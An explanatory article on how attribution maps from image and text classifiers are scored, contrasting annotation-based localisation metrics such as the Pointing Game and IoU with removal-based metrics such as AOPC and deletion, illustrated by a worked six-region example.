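# Ground-truth annotations in the evaluation of explanations, and the metrics that do without them

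## Attribution maps and two ways to score them

An attribution map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, that show how much each part mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. For example, an image classifier is a model that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category in a list. An attribution map for its "car" score gives a number to every pixel or region of the photograph. Researchers usually display these numbers as colours laid over the photograph and call the result a heatmap or saliency map. In text, the parts are words, and the display looks like highlighting.

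Attribution maps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people. Dozens of methods produce these maps, and they often disagree, so researchers need ways to score the maps. One way is to compare a map with boxes, outlines or passages of text that people have marked by hand. These annotations are a kind of ground truth, the machine learning term for reference answers used as correct in a test. Another way, which needs no hand annotation, is to remove the parts of the input ranked highest in the map and record how the model's output changes.

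### Dividing up the credit

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. Let F be the function that a network computes, with an output between 0 and 1, and let x be an input with n parts, x₁ to xₙ. An attribution is a list of n numbers, a₁ to aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to a baseline input x′. The baseline represents absence, because when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with the case where the cause is missing. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black image as the baseline. Their own method, integrated gradients, also satisfies completeness, which means that the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

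For a linear model the list is easy to obtain. Such a model multiplies each part of the input by a fixed coefficient and adds the products, so each product is that part's contribution. A deep network passes the input through many non-linear layers, where the effect of one pixel can depend on all the others, and there is no single agreed way to split the output among the pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method rests on assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent. The assumptions matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A value of 1 would mean that two methods put the parts in the same order, and 0 that their orders had nothing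 to do with each other.)

### The missing answer key

To test a classifier, people label a set of photographs, the classifier predicts the labels, and the tester counts the matches. Testing an attribution map the same way would require a record of which parts of each photograph the network used, and nobody has such a record for a trained network. Engineers can print every weight and intermediate value, often millions of numbers, but none of them shows that the network relied more on the road than on the wheels. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications that introduce metrics for explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) say ground truth is lacking because it would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. *Quantus*, by Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), points to a more basic difficulty: the field has no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation.

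Human judgement is no substitute for ground truth. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that anyone who understood a model well enough to grade an explanation of it would not need the explanation. People can judge whether a map seems sensible, but that is a poor guide to whether it is correct. A map that highlights the car may come from a sound method and a model that relies on the car, or from a faulty method and a model that relies on the road. A map that highlights the road may be an accurate picture of a flawed model or an inaccurate picture of a good one. Dembinsky and colleagues find that a viewer who goes by appearances reaches the right conclusion in only one of these four situations. Sundararajan and colleagues met a similar problem in 2017. None of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished a fault in the model from a fault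 in the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose every X-ray with a tumour in the training set also happens to have a small cross at the bottom. The model will learn to rely on the cross. A correct attribution map for this model highlights the cross, but a doctor who sees the map will probably call it bad because the tumour is somewhere else.

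The right attribution map depends on both the image and the model, but a hand-drawn box around a tumour describes only the image. Two classifiers that both give the correct answer may use different parts of the picture, so one box cannot be the correct map for both. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, saying that annotations exist for a target's location but not for attribution, and that a metric that uses them is using a proxy.

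### Labels, boxes, masks and rationales

Existing annotations differ a good deal in how much information they contain about location. The least informative is the class label, which names what an input shows. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known collection, in which people labelled each photograph with one of 1,000 categories. A class label might record that an image contains cars, but not where they are. This is enough to train a classifier and measure its accuracy.

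A bounding box adds a rectangle around the object. The ImageNet paper's example is a screwdriver centred at position (20, 25), 50 pixels wide and 30 high. Four numbers define the rectangle, and everything inside it counts as the object, including background in the corners or road visible under a car. A segmentation mask marks each pixel as belonging to the object or not, and *A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications* (2021) notes that it can leave out holes in the object. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, a mask has 50,176 yes-or-no entries, compared with four numbers for the box and none for the label. Anyone with a mask can get the box by taking the smallest rectangle that contains it, and anyone with a labelled box can drop the coordinates and keep the label, but the mask can't be recovered from the box, or the box from the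 label.

ImageNet's organisers introduced a localisation task in 2011 to find out whether algorithms had learned what an object looks like or only the context in which it tends to appear. For that task, annotators drew boxes on all the validation and test images but only some of the training images. The boxes are used to grade a model's prediction of where an object, such as a car, is in the image. Researchers also compare these boxes with attribution maps, which are supposed to show what made the model give "car" a high score rather than where the car is.

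Annotators also have to decide what to mark. In *Microsoft COCO*, a dataset with 2.5 million masks, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) distinguish "things", such as a person or a car, from "stuff", which has no clear boundaries, such as sky, street and grass. They had annotators mark only things, although they expected that stuff could supply useful context. So if a classifier recognises cars partly by the street beneath them, a map scored against those masks gets no credit for highlighting the street.

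The closest counterpart of a mask in text is a rationale. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven language datasets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) define rationales as snippets that support an output. In the movie-review dataset, annotators marked the text that justifies each review's label of "positive" or "negative". Unlike a mask, which shows where an object is, a rationale records a person's judgment of where the evidence is. It can also be incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish sufficient rationales, which contain enough evidence to support the label, from comprehensive ones, which contain all of it. If a reviewer praises a film in five places and the annotator marks two, the marking is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the other three passages are also evidence.

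A perfect mask can differ from a perfect attribution map even when the model is working correctly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) give the example of a handwritten 3 in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. A heatmap that covers all the digit's ink is an accurate mask, but most of that ink would also be there in an 8. The horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left together distinguish the 3, but a mask of the digit leaves out the missing stroke because it is blank paper.

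### Agreement with people and effect on the model

A localisation score measures how well an attribution map agrees with a location annotation. It can be the share of the map's total that falls inside a box or, as in the Pointing Game, whether the map's highest point lands on the object. A removal-based metric measures how the model's output changes after removing the parts that the map ranks highest or lowest. Samek and colleagues proposed an early general version for images, which replaces regions in the order the heatmap ranks them and tracks the drop in the classifier's score. The later deletion metric follows the same idea.

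A localisation score requires only the map and the annotation, so the scorer no longer needs the model once the map exists. Han and Kim (2026) make this point about heart ultrasound in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*. Researchers in that field compare maps with an expert's tracing of the left ventricle, and Han and Kim note that "neither term involves the model". To learn whether the model uses the ventricle, they replace that region and see how far the prediction moves. A removal-based metric likewise requires running the model again on altered inputs, with replacement content for whatever was removed, but it requires no annotation.

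The two calculations correspond to two qualities of an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider the right evidence, or, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, how convincing it is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The map of the X-ray cross, for example, is faithful but implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at the prediction.

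Localisation scores measure plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) observes that researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators, and DeYoung and colleagues state that such agreement does not establish whether the model relied on the highlighted words. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that faithfulness tests should not use human-provided labels at all, partly because a good explanation method should work on wrong predictions as well as right ones. If a classifier mistakes a van for a boat, the photograph contains no boat for an annotator to outline.

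An explanation can help people without reflecting what the model used, as an example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose a text system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users will soon do better with the highlighting than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though none of the highlights reflects what the model used.

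Removal-based metrics are probably best described as attempts to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies, because nobody can observe the decision process directly. It notes that the tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary between tasks and models. One assumption that bears directly on attribution maps is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption but do not endorse it. A real network may well treat the wheels as evidence of a car only when it can also detect the body, in which case no single score for the wheels is quite right.

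### Six regions and two maps

An invented model that meets the linearity assumption exactly makes the difference between the two kinds of score easier to follow. Let a photograph consist of six regions of equal size: car body, wheels, road, tree, sky and sign. The model computes its score for "car" as

score = 0.05 + 0.40 × road + 0.30 × body + 0.15 × wheels + 0.05 × tree

where each name stands for 1 if the region is visible and 0 if somebody has removed it. The sky and the sign do not appear in the formula and have no effect. With everything visible the score is 0.95, and with everything removed it is 0.05. The road has the largest weight, as it might in a classifier whose training photographs nearly always showed cars on roads. An annotator who marks the car, however, marks the body and the wheels.

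Two attribution methods now produce two maps of this photograph, each scaled to add up to 1.

| Region | Weight in the model | In the annotation | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car body | 0.30 | yes | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Wheels | 0.15 | yes | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Road | 0.40 | no | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Tree | 0.05 | no | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Sky | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Sign | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |

Map B is proportional to the model's weights. With the empty picture as the baseline, the contributions must add up to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 to satisfy completeness. The four weights also sum to 0.90, and dividing each weight by this total gives the figures in the last column. The road, for example, gets 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44. In Map A, the body has the highest value and the wheels the second highest, while the road gets no more than the tree.

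Map B is therefore the faithful map, and no one could be sure of that without the formula. Someone who had only the photograph and the two maps would very likely prefer Map A.

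## How localisation scores use boxes and masks

Localisation scores turn the preference for Map A into a number. Let aₚ be an attribution map's value at pixel p, M the set of pixels inside the annotated box or mask, and |M| the number of pixels in M. In the six-region photograph, each region counts as one pixel and M contains the car body and the wheels, so |M| = 2.

### From map and mask to number

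The Pointing Game uses only the highest point of the map. If the pixel with the largest aₚ belongs to M, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the game and computed

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

for each object category, then averaged over the categories. Map A peaks on the car body, which is a hit. Map B peaks on the road, which is a miss. Without M there would be a peak at some position and nothing to compare it with.

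When several pixels in a map tie for the highest value, *Playing the network backward* (2026) counts a hit if any of them lies in the mask. A map with the same value everywhere would therefore score a hit on every image.

*Score-CAM* (2019), which introduced an attribution method of the same name, extended the game to the whole map. Its energy-based version is the share of the map's total that falls inside the annotation:

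energy score = (sum of aₚ over the pixels in M) / (sum of aₚ over all pixels)

(The formula printed in that paper has the same sum in the numerator and denominator, so it would always equal 1. The paper's text describes the version given here, and *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) prints it correctly.) Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call this ratio relevance mass accuracy. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) notes a third name, attribution localisation. The versions can still give different numbers because some researchers first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the minimum changes the ratio, although dividing by the maximum does not.

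Maps A and B each add up to 1, so each map's score equals the numerator, which is the sum of its values inside the annotation. That sum is 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 for Map A and 0.33 + 0.17 = 0.50 for Map B. Without M, the numerator is undefined and only the total remains, which is the same for both maps.

Relevance rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, ignores the size of the values and uses only their order. Take the K highest pixels, where K = |M|, and count how many lie in the annotation:

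rank accuracy = |top K pixels ∩ M| / |M|

The annotation here determines both how many pixels to take and which of them count. With K = 2, Map A's top regions are the body and the wheels, so it scores 1. Map B's are the road and the body, so it scores 1/2.

Top-k intersection is nearly the same calculation, but the researcher fixes k in advance and divides by k instead of |M|. With k = 1 it is the Pointing Game, and with k = |M| it is rank accuracy. *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (2021) used it with k = 1,000 on a model that guesses where a photograph was taken. In that study, M could be any labelled region, such as sky or ground, because the aim was to find which kinds of region influenced the guess. The choice of k can change how two maps compare. With k = 3, Map A's third region is the road or the tree and Map B's is the wheels, so both maps score 2/3.

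The remaining score deals with a mismatch that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of eight annotated image datasets, describe as an obstacle to comparison: maps are continuous, but annotations are usually yes-or-no. The usual solution is a threshold τ. Let S be the set of pixels with aₚ ≥ τ. Then intersection over union (IoU) is

IoU = |S ∩ M| / |S ∪ M|

or the area that S and M share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It equals 1 only when the two coincide. If the annotation is a box, researchers often draw the tightest box around S first and compare the two boxes.

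With τ at half of each map's maximum, Map A keeps the body and the wheels, so its IoU is 1. Map B keeps the road and the body. Map B and the annotation cover three regions between them and share one, so its IoU is 1/3. The table shows these results and those for a lower threshold, one fifth of the maximum.

| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | hit | miss |
| Energy score, or relevance mass accuracy | 0.80 | 0.50 |
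| Relevance rank accuracy (K = 2) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Top-k intersection with k = 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | 1 | 1/3 |
| IoU, threshold at one fifth of the maximum | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Since none of the formulas involves the model, Map A scores better on most rows even though Map B is the faithful one. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) describes the mask in the Pointing Game as marking "the true features that contribute to the model's output". A mask of the car does that only if the model relied on the car and nothing else. The VXAI catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, states the assumption that if the model predicts accurately, it does so for the intended reasons.

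### Pointing at the middle of the picture

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a map could locate one kind of object in a crowded scene. They took three image classifiers trained on ImageNet and retrained the output layers on the PASCAL VOC07 and COCO datasets. The test used the boxes on 4,952 VOC07 images and the masks on 40,137 COCO images. For every category present in an image, they computed a map and checked where it peaked. They took the categories from the image's labels, so the classifier did not have to predict them correctly.

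They widened each box or mask by a margin of 15 pixels, which made the comparison fairer to class activation mapping (CAM), one of the methods, whose maps were only 7 pixels along the shorter side. They also reported results on a "difficult" subset, because the game is trivial when one large object fills the picture. An image counted as difficult for a category if objects of that category covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category was present.

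The most useful line in their results is for a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. The table shows its percentage of hits alongside those of some of the attribution methods.

| Method | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (CNN-S classifier) | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
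| Gradient (GoogleNet classifier) | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop (GoogleNet classifier) | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it up at each layer, had a hit rate of 68.1% on VOC07. Always pointing at the centre, a rule that ignores both the image and the model, got 69.5%. With GoogleNet, layer-wise relevance propagation did slightly better than the centre rule, at 72.8%. The centre rule reaches more than four fifths of the best score in the table on VOC07, but only about half on COCO, so COCO seems to be the more informative test.

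Zhang and colleagues include among their typical failures a map for "sink" that peaks on the tap. They explain that taps and sinks often appear together, so the network's attention goes to the wrong object. If the network did recognise the sink by its tap, the attribution map peaked in the right place, but the pointing game still counted a miss.

### Choosing the threshold

The same paper includes a box test on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at τ = α × the map's mean, drew the tightest box around the remaining pixels and counted an error if its IoU with the annotated box was below 0.5. They chose α separately for each method by testing values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5 on held-out images. The best value was 5.0 for plain gradients, 1.0 for CAM and 0 for contrastive excitation backprop. They therefore needed annotations to choose α as well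 as to score the maps. They had also used held-out images to choose which layer of each classifier to use for their Pointing Game maps.

The contrastive method that won the Pointing Game had an error rate of 57.0% in the box test, while its non-contrastive version had the lowest error, 38.7%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the contrastive version did badly because its map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. A peak on the face counts as a hit in the Pointing Game, but a box around the face is much smaller than the box around the dog.

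Research in a neighbouring field, weakly supervised object localisation, shows how much the threshold can matter. Researchers there train a model on class labels alone and then use its score maps to draw boxes. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) re-examined several years of reported progress, in which accuracy had risen from 49.4% to 62.3% on a dataset of birds and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. But some papers used a fixed threshold, usually 0.2 of the maximum, and others tuned it, in one case by "observing a few qualitative results". When Choe and colleagues gave every method the same amount of annotated data for tuning and its own best threshold, the five newer methods showed no major improvement over CAM, the 2016 baseline. A model trained directly on those annotated images, ten per class for ImageNet, did better than all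 of them.

Their remedy for boxes is to stop fixing τ. Let BoxAcc(τ, δ) be the share of images on which the box drawn at threshold τ has an IoU of at least δ with an annotated box. Then

MaxBoxAcc(δ) = the largest value of BoxAcc(τ, δ) over all τ

This is fairer to methods whose maps have unusual ranges, but finding the best τ requires annotations. For masks they propose pixel average precision, which covers all thresholds at once. As τ falls, S grows and includes more of the mask. At each step the researcher records precision, the share of S that lies in M, and weights it by the share of M newly added to S. Map A scores 1, because both car regions enter S before anything else. Map B scores 1/2 × 1/2 for the body, which enters after the road, plus 2/3 × 1/2 for the wheels, or about 0.58.

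Choe and colleagues prove that if any part of the background is stronger evidence for the class than some part of the object, no threshold can recover the object exactly, even with perfect knowledge of the evidence. In their example, water appears in more duck photographs than ducks' feet do. Map B has this problem because the road ranks above the whole car, and its highest IoU at any threshold is 2/3.

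Recent papers usually fix a threshold and check others. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues (2026), who test a new CAM method on everyday photographs and brain scans, threshold at half the maximum and repeat the comparison at 0.3 and 0.7. For small objects in the photographs, their method comes first at 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.7, where too little of its compact map remains above the threshold. Some papers also use annotations to choose other settings. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose their method's layers and weights by its localisation scores on separate training images. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of merging a map's three colour channels into one, and reported each method's results with whichever gave it the highest score.

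### Object size

A map that spreads its values evenly over the image has an energy score of |M| / N, where N is the number of pixels in the image, so its score is high when the object is large. In the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs used by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, the annotated objects cover 44.4% of the image on average, while the brain tumours cover about 3.3%. Their method puts a median of 78.3% of the map inside the boxes on the photographs and 4.8% inside the tumour masks.

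To make such figures comparable, they report lift, which is the energy score divided by the object's share of the image. An even map has a lift of 1. The order then reverses, with a lift of 1.71 for the photographs and 2.31 for the tumours. In the six-region example the car covers a third of the picture, so Map A's lift is 2.4 and Map B's is 1.5. A drawback of lift is that its highest possible value, N / |M|, depends on the object's size. This maximum is about 2.25 for an object covering 44.4% of the image but around 30 for a tumour of average size, so the photographs' 1.71 is arguably a better result than the tumours' 2.31.

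The photo-geolocation paper had already divided top-k intersection by the relative size of the region, for the same reason. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time series, offers two other corrections. One adjusts ranking scores for how much of the input the ground truth covers. The other converts each value in the map to the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the map's mean, then averages these over the annotated positions. A map unrelated to the annotation should score about zero, however large the annotated part is.

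Size affects IoU differently. When the box covers nearly half the picture, a diffuse map overlaps it more than a concentrated one does. On the VOC photographs, Grad-CAM++, a gradient-based variant of CAM, has the highest IoU of the methods that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compare, at 42.8%, but a lift of only 1.40. Their own method has a much higher lift but a lower IoU, at 26.1%. For objects covering less than a tenth of the image, their method has the highest IoU, at 33.3%. An average over all sizes hides this change in ranking, which is a good reason to report results by object size, as they do.

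In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) try to correct for diffuse maps by changing the IoU formula. Their Compact IoU divides the overlap by |S| alone instead of |S ∪ M|, so every pixel of S outside the mask lowers the score. They apply it to models that first detect named concepts, such as "horn", and then predict a class from them. A rival model leads slightly on ordinary IoU for the concept maps, 17.1% to 16.2%, but theirs leads on Compact IoU, 44.6% to 39.3%. However, Compact IoU doesn't penalise a map for missing most of the mask, so a map reduced to a single pixel inside the mask would score 1.

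IoU also penalises the same position error more heavily when the object is small. *Reading What Images Imply* (2026) shows that two square boxes of side l, offset horizontally by d pixels, have an IoU of (l − d) / (l + d). An error of 10 pixels therefore leaves an IoU of 0.82 for boxes 100 pixels wide, but 0.33 for boxes 20 pixels wide. The 15-pixel margin in the Pointing Game instead makes small objects easier to hit, because it enlarges a target of 10 by 10 pixels to 40 by 40, sixteen times the area. The margin was meant for 7-pixel maps, but it is still the default in the TorchRay software, and *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) used it unchanged.

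### Centred objects and loose boxes

The centre baseline does well because photographers put their subject in the middle. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured this on ImageNet's validation boxes in *Corner Cases* and found that most box centres lie near the centre of the image, very few lie in the corners, and the objects fill about half of the image on average. A method that always produced a soft blob in the middle would score well on such pictures, whatever the classifier computed.

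The simplest safeguard is to report the centre baseline next to the attribution methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still lists the centre in its Pointing Game table, at 27.8%. Another option is to choose harder images. The Score-CAM paper leaves out images in which the object fills more than half the frame or has more than one box, and tests on 500 of the rest. Arras and colleagues avoid the problem by generating scenes with objects in random places.

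Choices like these make it hard to compare figures between papers. Score-CAM's energy score is 63.7% in its own paper but 51.1% in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, which averages over 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet images. The Score-CAM paper left out large objects, which should have lowered its figure, so something else must explain the gap. Grad-CAM scores about 48% in both papers.

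The background inside a box can also change the result. If the annotator of the six-region photograph had drawn a box that included the road under the car, Map B would have scored a hit with no change to the model or either map. Its mass accuracy would have risen from 0.50 to 0.94, ahead of Map A's 0.90.

The centre of a box can even lie off the object, as with a ring or a bent arm. *Small Vision-Language Models Are Fast Self-Checking Pointing Decision Models* (2026) tested models that respond to a request with an object's coordinates, and found 305 test images where this happens. A model trained partly on boxes pointed at the empty box centre in 31.5% of them. These models produce points rather than attribution maps, but the same problem affects the Pointing Game, which would have counted all of those points as hits if boxes were the reference.

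Masks solve this, and the Score-CAM paper said they would be more accurate than boxes, but someone has to make them. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), also about pointing models, uses the segmentation model SAM to turn each annotated box into a mask, and counts a point as correct only if it falls inside the mask. This takes little effort, but the masks are a model's predictions. Fatima and colleagues tried using SAM masks to cut out ImageNet objects, found some of the masks too poor, and went back to boxes.

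### Coarse maps

CAM methods usually compute their map at the network's last convolutional layer, where the image has shrunk to a small grid, and then enlarge the map. In the brain-scan classifier of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, this grid is 8 by 8. Pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the scan on average, or 0.9 of a cell. The enlarged map peaks at the centre of some cell, so if the tumour lies between the centres, no map from that layer can score a hit. Grad-CAM++ scored a hit on 0.7% of these tumours. A miss here is weak evidence about how well the method assigns credit to parts of the image.

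Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target needs to span about two cells in each direction, or four in all, for the Pointing Game to be a fair test. They call this a geometric argument rather than a theorem, and it seems somewhat loose, since a square one cell wide contains a cell centre wherever it lies. Their measurements put the changeover between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. To address the problem, they combine the coarse map with one from an earlier layer with a 30 by 30 grid, where the average pituitary tumour covers 12.7 cells. The hit rate on these tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. Because this improves the map but leaves the metric unchanged, anyone comparing methods with different grid sizes still needs to report how many cells the targets cover.

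### Several objects in one picture

If a photograph shows five cars, the Pointing Game counts a hit when the map's peak lies on any of them, so a map that highlights only one car still scores a hit. Its energy score may also be perfect, because everything it highlights is inside the annotation. But its IoU with a mask of all five cars would be low.

The box test of Choe and colleagues originally drew one box, around the largest connected patch of S, and accepted a match with any annotated box. This works best when there is one large object. They later replaced it with MaxBoxAccV2, which takes the best match between all the boxes drawn from the map and all the annotated ones, and averages the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the extended version of their paper, uses MaxBoxAccV2 throughout its protocol. The new measure no longer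 assumes a large object, but one good match is still enough, so a map can pass while missing the other four cars.

Scoring is harder when a picture contains objects of different sizes. *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (2025) studies models that outline the most eye-catching objects in a picture. It proves that two common measures, average pixel error and the F-measure, weight each object by its area, so a model can score well by outlining a bus correctly and missing the cyclist beside it. The paper proposes versions of these measures without this weighting. The same idea would suit attribution maps, but it needs annotations that separate individual objects, which a single mask covering everything labelled "car" does not do.

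## How removal-based metrics work without annotations

A removal-based metric uses the model's output on altered inputs instead of the annotated pixels M. If the score for "car" falls from 0.95 to 0.55 when a researcher removes the road from the six-region photograph, then the model was using the road.

### The model's output as the reference

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of difference. To learn whether something is a cause, one compares a case that includes it with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. In everyday life people usually have to imagine the second case, but a researcher can produce it by running a trained network on the same photograph with one region missing. Covert and colleagues stress that this identifies causes of the model's output, which may not be causes of anything in the world.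 For example, a classifier may well answer "car" because a photograph shows a road, even though the road doesn't make it a photograph of a car.

With six regions, a researcher could test all 64 combinations of visible and missing regions. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 2 to the power of 50,176 combinations, so a metric can test only a tiny fraction of them. Removal-based metrics use the attribution map to choose which ones. The researcher removes parts in the order given by the map, and the model's outputs show whether the important parts came first. Each map therefore produces its own series of altered pictures, whereas a localisation test compares every map with the same M.

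### Region perturbation

The 2015 procedure of Samek and colleagues extends an earlier test that flipped single black-or-white pixels. It has three steps:

1. Sort the regions of image x by their heatmap values, highest first.
2. Starting from x⁽⁰⁾ = x, replace the contents of one region at a time, so that x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. Stop after L steps.
3. Run the model on each x⁽ᵏ⁾ and record its score f(x⁽ᵏ⁾).

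The result is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × sum over k = 0 to L of [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

averaged over all images. It is the average distance between the starting score and the falling curve, so higher is better. With L = 2 in the six-region photograph, Map A removes the body and then the wheels. The drops are 0, 0.30 and 0.45, which gives an AOPC of 0.25. Map B removes the road and then the body, for drops of 0, 0.40 and 0.70 and an AOPC of 0.37. M appears nowhere in the calculation.

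Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet and two collections of scenes, MIT Places and SUN397. They used two existing classifiers without changing them. In each image, they replaced the first 100 regions, each 9 by 9 pixels and together covering 15.7% of the image, with random colours. They repeated this ten times to average out the randomness. Every heatmap explained the class that the network had predicted, so the test, which Samek and colleagues call "fully unsupervised", used no labels.

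Testing one heatmap method on one dataset required about five million runs of the classifier (5,040 images × 100 steps × 10 repeats). Two configurations of the test took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. Samek and colleagues chose 5,040 images as a compromise between coverage and running time, whereas the size of a localisation test is limited by the number of annotated images.

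An AOPC means little by itself, because any picture loses some of its score when parts of it are removed. Samek and colleagues therefore included a random ordering of regions as a baseline, much like the image centre in the Pointing Game. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. Deconvolution, which projects a network's activity back onto the pixels, came second. Sensitivity maps, which show how strongly the score responds to tiny changes in each pixel, came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than the random ordering. Samek and colleagues suggest that the SUN397 images were unfamiliar to the classifier, which was trained on MIT Places. All the methods were closer to random on scenes than on ImageNet's objects, probably because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere.

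The same year, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used both removal and annotations, for different purposes. They wanted to know how much two image classifiers relied on context. One was a deep network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises an image's local features. They first removed regions in the order of the Fisher vector classifier's LRP heatmaps and found that its score fell faster than with a random order. This established that the heatmaps had something to do with the classifier. Only then did they use the bounding boxes of PASCAL VOC to compute

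outside-inside ratio = mean relevance outside the box / mean relevance inside the box

For the six-region photograph, the ratio is 0.5 for Map B and 0.125 for Map A. If a map is faithful, a high ratio means that the classifier relies on context, not that the map is flawed. For example, the heatmaps for "boat" showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the water. Removal could check the heatmaps without boxes, but measuring how much of the evidence lay outside the object still required boxes.

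### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two metrics that follow the output until nothing of the image is left, or until all of it is back. They wanted a test that would not count against a map for correctly highlighting the road. For deletion, the researcher records the probability of the predicted class, sets the N highest-ranked pixels to black, records the probability again, and continues until the whole image is black. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If h₀ to hₙ are the n + 1 recorded values, then

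deletion = (1/n) × [(h₀ + hₙ)/2 + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁]

Removing regions in the order a good map ranks them makes the probability fall early, so a lower score is better. The table shows the calculation for the six-region photograph, with one region removed at each step.

| Regions removed | Map A | Score | Map B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.95 | | 0.95 |
| 1 | car body | 0.65 | road | 0.55 |
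| 2 | wheels | 0.50 | car body | 0.25 |
| 3 | road | 0.10 | wheels | 0.10 |
| 4 | tree | 0.05 | tree | 0.05 |
| 5 | sky | 0.05 | sky | 0.05 |
| 6 | sign | 0.05 | sign | 0.05 |
| Area | | 0.31 | | 0.25 |

For Map A the sum in brackets is 0.50 + 0.65 + 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.85, and a sixth of that is 0.31. The road and the tree tie in Map A, and removing the tree first would raise Map A's area to 0.37. Map B does better on this metric, although Map A did better on most of the localisation scores. Map B's area of 0.25 is the lowest possible on this model, because its order always removes the largest remaining weight. A random order averages 0.50.

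The deletion score depends only on the order in which a map ranks the regions, so map B's correct proportions do not improve it. A map that gave the road 0.97 and the body, wheels and tree 0.01 or less, in that order, would also score 0.25.

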